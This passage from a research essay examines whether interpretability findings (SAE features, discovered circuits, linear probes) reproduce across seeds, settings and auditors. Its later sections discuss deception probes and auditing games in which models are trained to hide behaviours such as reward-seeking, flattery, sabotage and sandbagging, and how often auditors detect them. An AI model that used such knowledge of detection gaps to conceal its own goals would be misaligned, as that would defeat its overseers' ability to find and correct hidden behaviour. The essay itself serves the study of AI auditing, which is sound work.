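The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. At every layer, simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT's classifiers did significantly better only at the middle layers. Layers that fail this test can still contain the information, because even a random network passes on which words a text contains, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review. However, the classifiers' accuracy on reviews can't be cited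 as evidence that BERT learned to work out sentiment. Changing the classifiers' seeds would not have exposed this problem, because the information is in BERT's activations whichever seed is used.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters against a control, SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

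That last result suggests that readable features can come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Even a random network tends to give the word "dog" similar activations wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for "dog", and the label "dog" will correctly predict when that feature is active. However, Heap and colleagues also counted the distinct tokens that activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

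#### Random parts inside the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE instead. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting weights. In a third version, they let the decoder train but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The third version nearly matched fully trained SAEs. A classifier limited to one feature scored 0.69 with the third version and 0.72 with a trained SAE. On a test of causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. A frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored at most 0.62 on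 causal editing. On the single-feature classifier, however, a frozen decoder and a trained SAE both scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting. In a dictionary of more than 73,000 features, some will match almost any category by chance.

The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. Their third version is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the SAE can still learn something real.

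### Why a readable label is not enough

That third version also shows how a feature can have a good label and still fail to recur. Suppose that two runs start a feature at the unrelated directions $u$ and $u'$, and that both turn it as far as they can towards the same true direction $t$, with all three at right angles. The results are

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,t, \qquad d' = 0.8\,u' + 0.6\,t,$$

and the cosine between them is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The encoders are free to learn, so both features could be active on the same passages and a language model could correctly give them the same label. At the usual threshold of 0.7, both would count as orphans. Removing them would also have different side effects, because most of each direction comes from its random start.

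A description score doesn't compare the feature against a second dictionary or an untrained network, so it can't show that the feature would recur or that the network learned it.

A label can also describe a broader range of text than the feature responds to. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. These features were inactive up to four times as often on Serbian versions of the same content as on reworded English versions. Because Karne chose the features for their activity on English and Russian, this figure probably overstates the gap between languages.

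A second comparison avoids that problem. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without loss. The features missed Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. Two auditors could use the same dictionary and label for "violent content", test the label in different languages, and disagree about whether it works.

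### Which kinds of finding hold up

Findings about many features at once have been the most robust. Karne measured the overlap between the sets of features that two sentences activate, dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The pattern held when Karne changed the SAE's width and sparsity setting, and it appeared in smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs. Comparisons of sets can hold across dictionaries because they don't depend on any particular feature recurring.

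Some individual features are dependable too. In Li's three settings, 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled features passed the output test with their matches in all four other SAEs. In most of those SAEs, the features that passed explained more variance than random groups of the same size, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features account for most of the reconstruction. The direction of a causal effect has also transferred well, at least for features that respond to single words.

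Claims about the size of an effect, or about how much a model relies on one feature, have been much less reliable. The same is true of claims that a model lacks a concept, as the searches for a refusal feature illustrate, and of complete lists of features, unless the dictionary is tiny and its size is fixed in advance. Audits for dangerous behaviour often need these less reliable kinds of claim. For example, the claim "this model has a feature for recognising that it is being tested, and removing it changes the model's answers" depends on one feature, probably a rare one, on its label, and on the measured effect of removing it. An auditor would have to repeat the removal with other seeds and another family of SAEs, and compare the result with a control, before a client could rely on the claim.

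## Do circuits and probes vary less than dictionaries?

Two auditors who train SAEs have to work out which of their features correspond before they can compare results. Circuits and probes mostly avoid that problem. A circuit is a subset of the network's own components and connections, which are the same for everyone. A probe learns to detect a property that the analyst has chosen and labelled in advance. The common versions of both also don't depend on random starting weights, but they do depend on the examples the analyst collects and the settings they pick.

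### How circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are its MLPs and its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. An edge connects two components if the earlier one's output is part of the later one's input. A common version of this graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the analyst tries to find the few that produce one behaviour.

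The analyst starts by defining the behaviour with pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification, for example, the model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". A corrupted version replaces the second "Tom" with a third name, so the text no longer determines the answer.

Next, each edge $e$ gets a score for its effect on the task:

$$S(e) = Y\big(x,\, M_e(x_{corr})\big) - Y\big(x,\, M_e(x)\big).$$

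Here $Y$ measures how strongly the model's output favours the right answer, and $M_e(x)$ is the signal the edge carries on prompt $x$. The analyst runs the model on the clean prompt $x$ but replaces one edge's signal with the one from the corrupted prompt $x_{corr}$. The more the output changes, the more the behaviour depends on that edge.

The analyst then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the strongest edges. To test the resulting circuit, the analyst runs the model with clean signals on those edges and corrupted signals on all the others. If the answers match those of the full model, the circuit reproduces the behaviour. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the answers differ.

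Scoring every edge exactly takes a separate run per edge and prompt, so most analysts estimate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the gradient, the rate at which $Y$ responds to that signal. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. ACDC instead removes edges one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

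### How much circuits vary

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33, so this measure is stricter than the percentage of shared edges, which would be 50%. By the same calculation, the two Pythia dictionaries that shared 42% of their features would have an overlap of about 0.27.

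Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation at each step. They computed the scores exactly on GPT-2 small and found that an edge's score varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the error to about 10% of the mean. An error of that size is small compared with the gap between a strong edge and a weak one, but it can reorder edges near the cutoff.

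To see how this affects circuits, they drew 100 new samples with replacement from each set of prompts and ran EAP-IG on each. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56:

| Overlap after resampling | Choosing a later year | Indirect object | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

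An overlap of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. That is more than most pairs of dictionaries share, but the comparison is loose because edges have to be identical, while features only have to point in similar directions. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only verb agreement on GPT-2 meets this threshold, and the circuits they list for that task under the same default settings contain a single edge.

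Average overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than with resampled data. This is odd, because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset. Circuit quality may partly explain the difference. For the indirect object task on Llama 3.2 1B, circuit error was 0.66 with resampled data and 0.15 with new datasets. However, overlap on the later-year task also rose, from 0.42 to 0.74, without any improvement in error.

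The lowest overlaps came from changing the method. Méloux and colleagues ran seven defensible variants on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and compared every circuit with the median one. The overlap fell to 0.09 on the later-year task and 0.07 on the indirect object task. Both figures come from tiny circuits. The later-year circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three, while the indirect object circuits have nine and six edges and share one.

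These circuits also probably explain little. On the indirect object task, the five variants that replaced signals in the same way all had an error of 0.69, whether they kept 3 edges or 12. On the later-year task, the corresponding five all had an error of 0.20. If different edges give the same error, the chosen edges probably have little influence on the answers. The results therefore show that analysts can report almost unrelated circuits, but they don't show that those circuits work equally well.

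Very low overlaps can also result from a difference in size alone. On the base version of the model, one variant kept 448 edges, while the median circuit had seven. Their overlap was 0.016, which means the larger circuit contained all seven. Edge selection is also not random. Across 330 circuits for the later-year task on GPT-2, with several settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared.

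### Three kinds of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes variation due to new prompts, variation due to new wording, and variation between individual prompts.

They trace part of the variation from new prompts to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a signal, even if the signal did most of its moving where the gradient was high. Suppose that two edges each add to the output as the input moves from corrupted to clean, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The first edge carries the signal $\alpha^2$ and contributes the square of its signal. The second carries $\alpha$ and contributes 0.8 times its signal. Replacing the first edge's signal changes the output by 1, and replacing the second's changes it by 0.8. But EAP-IG scores the first edge at

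$$1 \cdot \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and the second at 0.8, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal at that point. The first edge then correctly scores $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2 \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$. They prove that CEAP always ranks such additive contributions correctly and that EAP-IG doesn't. On four models, CEAP circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. Some of the variation between prompt samples is therefore estimation error that a better method can remove.

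Variation from new wording looks harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts written in different sentence patterns. The circuits fell into two groups, with high overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different patterns, so it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for the task. This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, but that figure excludes verb agreement. It also comes from circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can agree even if individual prompts use different edges.

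The variation between individual prompts is mostly an artefact of the measure. Let $Q$ be the change in the model's preference between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The score is

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{circuit}}{Q_{model}}\right| .$$

If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, $U$ is 5, even though the gap is only 0.05. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is four times as large, but $U$ is only 0.25. In one case $U$ was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts to which the full model barely responded. An auditor would probably be wrong to reject a circuit because of a few such prompts.

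### Many circuits for one computation

Low overlap matters less if the different circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether they do, using a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and has to answer D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words three times from each of four frequency bands and three times from a mixture, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

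Circuits from two draws of prompts in the same band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The average overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. In the largest model, 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three draws. Yet a circuit from one draw was about as accurate on another draw's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

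To check whether the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits served that band in particular, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that all five conditions shared. The other bands gained 81% to 97% as much accuracy as the band the edges came from. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the fully shared edges and the whole circuit. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from a choice between interchangeable edges. If either of two edges can carry a signal, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, and then has to keep the other.

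To check that their procedure could tell two known mechanisms apart, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Six of the ten models learned both rules and used separate components for them. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built for the purpose.

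This is good evidence against assuming that every new set of edges is a new mechanism, though it covers only one model family and two simple tasks. The second task, verb agreement, gave similar results. The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. A more fundamental limitation is that a transfer test measures only how well a circuit performs. If a model had two independent routes for copying any word, circuits that followed different routes would both pass, and the study leaves open whether such routes exist.

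An auditor could still safely report the edges shared by all conditions, which included most of the known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some attention heads mark what came before each word, and others use those marks to find where the current sequence appeared earlier and copy the word that followed it. Two auditors would probably agree that the model copies in this way but disagree about many individual edges.

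The same reasoning weakens the case that different sentence patterns use different mechanisms, since most of the evidence for it is low overlap between circuits. Wu and colleagues do report one case where the difference mattered. A circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence pushed the model towards singular verbs when they applied it to another. Systematically testing how circuits transfer between patterns would show whether such cases are common.

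The result of testing a circuit also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Under this looser rule, the accuracy of the fully shared edges in the largest Pythia model rose by 85 percentage points, which could change an auditor's verdict on the same circuit from nearly useless to nearly complete.

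### What certification guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the discovered circuit provably stable. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $q$, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if the algorithm selects it in more than a share $\tau$ (such as 95%) of runs, and rules it out if the algorithm rejects it equally often. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the circuit.

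The guarantee follows from a short argument. Editing the dataset can change a run only if the run includes an edited example. With $r$ edits, a run misses all of them with probability $q^r$, so the edits can change the share of runs that select a component by at most $1 - q^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau - (1 - q^r) \ge \tfrac12$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log q} \right\rfloor .$$

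The value of $r$ is 1 with $\tau = 0.95$ and $q = 0.6$, the setting for image models. It rises to 59 with $q = 0.99$, one of the settings for GPT-2. The GPT-2 datasets had 100 prompts, so a run at that setting includes one prompt on average and usually none of the edited ones.

Anani and colleagues state the theorem as a guarantee that the certified decisions stay the same after up to $r$ edits. Their proof shows only that no certified component loses its majority, which rules out opposite certified decisions but not different circuits. Suppose the algorithm selects a component in 96% of runs with $q = 0.6$. A single edit could lower that to 56%. The component would still have a majority but would fall short of 95%, so a second auditor with the edited dataset would leave it out.

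Runs with different seeds had an average overlap of 0.97, across 100 image classes and 40 seeds. The runs used the same images and discovery algorithm, and differed only in which images they randomly deleted. Without certification, the algorithm has no random step and would return the same circuit every time. So the 0.97 shows that certification adds little noise, and it isn't comparable with the 0.56 for resampled prompts.

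A more relevant test was to repeat the discovery on different kinds of pictures of the same objects. Certified circuits generally overlapped more across these datasets than ordinary circuits did, though on one dataset both varied widely between classes. So leaving out components with split votes seems to help beyond what the formal guarantee covers.

Certification doesn't cover changes to the discovery algorithm, scoring rule or type of corrupted prompt, which produced the lowest overlaps. It also can't show that a circuit is right, since an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would pass at any $r$. The accuracy figures don't show this either. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% and the full model only 7%, so the circuits describe the model's behavior on those photographs poorly. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of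 its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

### Probes

A linear probe learns a weight for each entry of an activation, plus a constant, and adds up the weighted entries to decide whether a property is present. The usual training method is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For $N$ activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it minimises

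$$L(w, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

This loss has only one minimum. Suppose two different weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ both reached it. At the midpoint between them, the first term is no higher than its average at the two ends, because it is convex, and the penalty is lower than its average by $\lambda \|w_1 - w_2\|^2 / 4$. The midpoint would therefore have a lower loss than the minimum, which is impossible. This argument fails for SAEs, because averaging two equally good dictionaries with their features in different orders gives a useless one.

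With the data and settings fixed, every seed therefore leads to the same linear probe if training converges. The penalty is needed when there are few examples. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, so with 400 examples, infinitely many directions would normally separate the two classes perfectly, and the penalty determines which one training finds. The loss of a probe with hidden layers generally has no single lowest point, so the seed can affect the result.

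The task the analyst trains the probe on matters much more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for deception. They gave the model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to act as an honest person and the other as a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. They left out the last few tokens so that the probe had to learn the intention rather than whether the statement was true.

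They then trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, layers, sets of facts and choices of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in performance each factor explained:

| Share of variance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Not explained by these | 23.6% | 18.4% |

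These shares depend on the range of options compared. On Gemma the comparison covered only three layers, all near the middle or in the second half of the model, and a wider range would probably have given layers a larger share. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new instruction pairs, including seven controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive. If the comparison included those controls, they would have inflated the share for instructions, since nobody would choose them for a deception probe. Still, the same factor dominates in two models of very different sizes.

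The choice of instruction pair can determine whether a probe does better or worse than guessing, which gives an AUC (a ranking score) of 0.5. On one set of lies about facts the model knows, told under pressure, the standard pair gave an AUC of 0.37, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.70. On a game in which the model has to lie convincingly, the standard pair already scored 0.98, and no specialised pair did noticeably better.

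Averaged over ten datasets, the standard pair scored 0.69, the best single pair 0.72, and the best specialised pair for each dataset 0.80. The last figure is somewhat too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's best pair using the same data they scored it on. Since even the best single pair gained little, they advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they want to detect and then use a probe matched to it.

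Low scores also don't mean that the information is missing from the activations. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.99 on nine of the ten datasets. An auditor who relied on the standard probe could therefore report that a model shows no internal sign of deception only because of the data the probe was trained on. Earlier deception probes also made the opposite error, often responding to harmless fiction and role-play.

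### Sensitive to chance or to choice

Dictionaries are sensitive to both the random seed and the analyst's settings. For circuits, random variation comes mainly from which prompts the auditor samples, and larger samples, better scoring and votes over several runs all reduce it. The choice of method and the wording of the task have larger effects, which more data won't remove. Chance has almost no effect on linear probes beyond the choice of examples, and their results depend almost entirely on the contrast the analyst trains them on.

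Repeating the analysis with new seeds, the usual check for reliability, is therefore least informative for probes. Ten auditors who trained the standard deception probe on the same data would all get 0.37 on the lies told under pressure, but their agreement wouldn't show whether a probe trained with another reasonable pair of instructions would have detected them.

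## Would two competent auditors make the same statement about one model?

Two auditors whose circuits share few edges could still tell a client the same thing about the model, or they could contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

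One such case doesn't show how often competent analysts disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this by running one circuit analysis with thousands of combinations of settings and comparing the resulting statements about the model.

### One analysis in thousands of versions

Psychologists call this design a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice in an analysis, runs every combination, and reports how much the conclusion varies. Mahale applied it to the indirect object task on GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. The seven choices were:

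- the quantity that scores each edge (seven options)
- the signal that replaces an edge left out of the circuit (seven)
- the type of corrupted prompt (four)
- the metric that judges the circuit (four)
- the threshold the circuit has to meet, which determines its size (three)
- the version of the prompts (two)
- the seed, which here only picks the sample of prompts (five)

A specification is one complete set of choices. Two of the seven replacement signals don't use corrupted prompts, so the second and third choices give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, and the full grid has

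$$7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$$

specifications. One way of scoring edges crashed in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

Mahale then used a fixed program, the claim map, to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation on the general logic of high-risk systems. In the main version of the claim map, the statement gives the band of layers that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The same circuit always produces the same statement, whereas a language model writing the statements would have added variation of its own.

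The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

Suppose three of five specifications yield "early layers" and two yield "late layers". Then the flip rate is $F = 1 - (6 + 2)/20 = 0.6$, because six of the ten possible pairs disagree. With nine possible statements, as here, $F$ can't go much above 0.89 even if all nine are equally common.

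### How often the statements differed

The flip rate was 0.73. The most common statement, produced by 41% of specifications, described a distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The second most common, produced by 28%, described a sparse circuit dominated by late layers.

These two statements mostly describe circuits of very different sizes, although Mahale considers them contradictory and a regulator who received both would probably agree. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had only 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000, which is nearly a third of all the edges in the model. The circuits with 10,000 edges all produced the same statement. Judging by the counts, it must have been the most common one, and two thirds of the circuits that produced it had 10,000 edges. A model's ten most influential edges could lie mostly in late layers while most of its top 10,000 lie in early ones, and both statements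 would then be accurate.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing a circuit shows the effect of that intervention on the prompts tested, but doesn't yet establish a unique location for the behaviour. An auditor who writes "the behaviour depends on early layers" in a filing without giving the method claims more than the experiment supports.

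When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.27, whether or not the statement mentioned size. That figure includes the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never produced different statements. Among circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 edges, Mahale's counts imply a flip rate of about 0.45. The agreement among the largest circuits is weak evidence about GPT-2, since random selections of 1,000 or more edges, which touch every attention head and MLP in the model, also always gave a single statement.

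Discovered circuits do carry some information, since their flip rate was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of equal size. The result doesn't depend much on where Mahale set the boundaries between size classes. Ten other ways of treating size gave flip rates between 0.57 and 0.77, and the lowest came from leaving size out of the statement.

A standard could require every auditor to make one of the choices in the same way. Mahale calculated how much that would help:

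| Choice that all auditors share | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric that judges the circuit | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Signal that replaces removed edges | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Quantity that scores edges | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Version of the prompts | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed | 0.731 | 0.001 |

Using the same seed barely makes two auditors more likely to agree, so an auditor learns very little about whether a colleague would agree by repeating the analysis with new samples of prompts. Using the same metric helps most, but the two would still disagree more than half the time.

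Mahale concludes that no single choice solves the problem, but the table shows only the effect of fixing one choice at a time. About 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) comes from how the replacement signal and the type of corrupted prompt combine, and size accounts for most of the disagreement. Fixing both choices could therefore lower the flip rate by far more than the reduction of about 0.03 from fixing either one alone.

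### Agreement beyond chance

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges often do the same job, so Mahale's conflicting statements might describe interchangeable circuits. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. Their results matched on 60% of prompts.

That percentage is hard to judge without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. Suppose that two auditors each approve 90% of the models they see, and that their decisions are unrelated. They will both approve 81% of models and both reject 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without sharing any insight. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *CUAAudit* (2026) uses it to compare AI models that judge whether software agents have completed their tasks. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance,

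$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the two auditors agreed on 91% of models instead of 82%, kappa would be $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$.

Agreement between Mahale's circuits was 60.3%, and chance alone would have given about 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale infers that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

This inference is weaker than it appears, because many of these circuits hardly perform the task. The smallest circuits gave the right answer on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Two circuits that are close to guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever edges they contain. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, and for them kappa depends on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts. Two circuits could share a mechanism and still err on different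 prompts. A direct test would check only the accurate circuits, to see whether each works on prompts where the other does, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

The low accuracy also affects how to interpret the flip rate. A third of the circuits used to compute it have only ten edges. A competent auditor would probably discard a circuit that can't reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain, even if every setting used to find it has a citation. Recomputing the flip rate for circuits above a minimum accuracy would show how much disagreement remains among analyses an auditor would file.

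### A pass mark for filed evidence

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is stable enough to file. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of specifications that give the commonest statement:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} .$$

The evidence is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$. The company filing the statement must list the defensible options with a citation for each, publish its claim map as fixed code, and report $\pi^*$, the flip rate, and the share of specifications that produced no result. A regulator then doesn't have to decide which analysis is right.

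At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the rule requires a $\pi^*$ of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 respectively. The GPT-2 statements reached 0.41. Mahale also tried five other versions of the claim map, for two audiences and three levels of detail. The highest $\pi^*$ was 0.73, for a statement with only two possible values, addressed to a person affected by a decision.

At the loosest pass mark, where 80% of specifications agree, the flip rate is still between 0.32 and 0.36, depending on how the remaining 20% divide. Two auditors would then disagree about a third of the time over evidence that had passed. Mahale's threshold for calling statements unstable was a flip rate of 0.20, so the same evidence could count as both unstable and fit to file.

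A company can also pass by choosing which options to list. If it declared that only circuits with at least 5,000 edges are defensible, $\pi^*$ would rise from 0.41 to 1 on Mahale's data, but random circuits of that size would pass too. Requiring citations prevents a company from inventing options but not from leaving them out. Some omissions are innocent. Mahale's list lacks optimal ablation, a published replacement method, because the software library doesn't offer it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes selectively building such lists as a persistent problem for multiverse studies in every field.

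A company could also move $\pi^*$ by adding options, because the rule gives every specification equal weight. One of Mahale's four metrics, comprehensiveness, supplied 52% of the circuits, because almost all of its specifications met the threshold while most of those using the other metrics failed. Adding more metrics of the same kind would move $\pi^*$ towards whatever statement those metrics support.

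The easiest way to pass is to make a weaker claim. The statement "some of the model's components produce this behaviour" would be the same for every circuit, so it would be uninformative. The rule therefore needs someone other than the company to fix the options and the claim map before anyone sees the results. It also needs a check that random circuits fail.

### How far the result reaches

Mahale studied one small model on one task. The statements describe where a computation happens and how large it is, whereas an auditor checking for dangerous behaviour would ask what the model does and why. A larger model has more components, which could raise or lower the flip rate. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia 160M, using the same task and almost the same grid, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

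The flip rate also leaves out the specifications that produced no circuit. If two auditors each picked one of the 15,840 specifications at random, both would find a circuit, and so have statements to compare, only 23% of the time. Half the time, one would find a circuit and the other wouldn't. Real auditors would adjust their settings until they found a circuit, which adds another undisclosed choice.

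Real auditors don't choose settings at random either. Many would keep a library's defaults or copy the settings from a well-known paper, so they would probably agree more often than the grid implies, but partly because they follow the same convention. Mahale's figure describes how far defensible analyses can diverge. Measuring their divergence in practice requires several auditors working independently on one model.

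### Repeated audits of one model

Auditing games come closest to testing whether two competent auditors would make the same statement about one model. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. So three of the six possible pairs of teams agreed on the right answer, and in the other three pairs only one team found it.

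Four teams are too few for a reliable rate, and games with human auditors are hard to scale up. Auditors can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer, and there are few experts to recruit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later game about models that deliberately underperform, had ten models but only one team of auditors, and states that this makes it impossible to estimate detection rates. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), one person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and results from a single auditor can't show whether two auditors would agree.

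AI agents can repeat an audit many times from the same starting point. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent played the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When a second layer of software ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat high, since Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

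A higher success rate doesn't necessarily bring more agreement. If each audit succeeds with probability $p$, two independent audits have different outcomes with probability

$$2p(1-p) .$$

If two audits each succeed independently with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 23% for single runs ($p = 0.13$) and 49% for pooled audits ($p = 0.42$). Pooled audits are much better, but two of them would disagree about twice as often, because single runs agree mainly when both fail. A client who saw only that two auditors had reached the same verdict couldn't tell whether both had succeeded or both had failed.

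#### Sixteen runs per model

Sheshadri and colleagues provide the most detailed data. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour.

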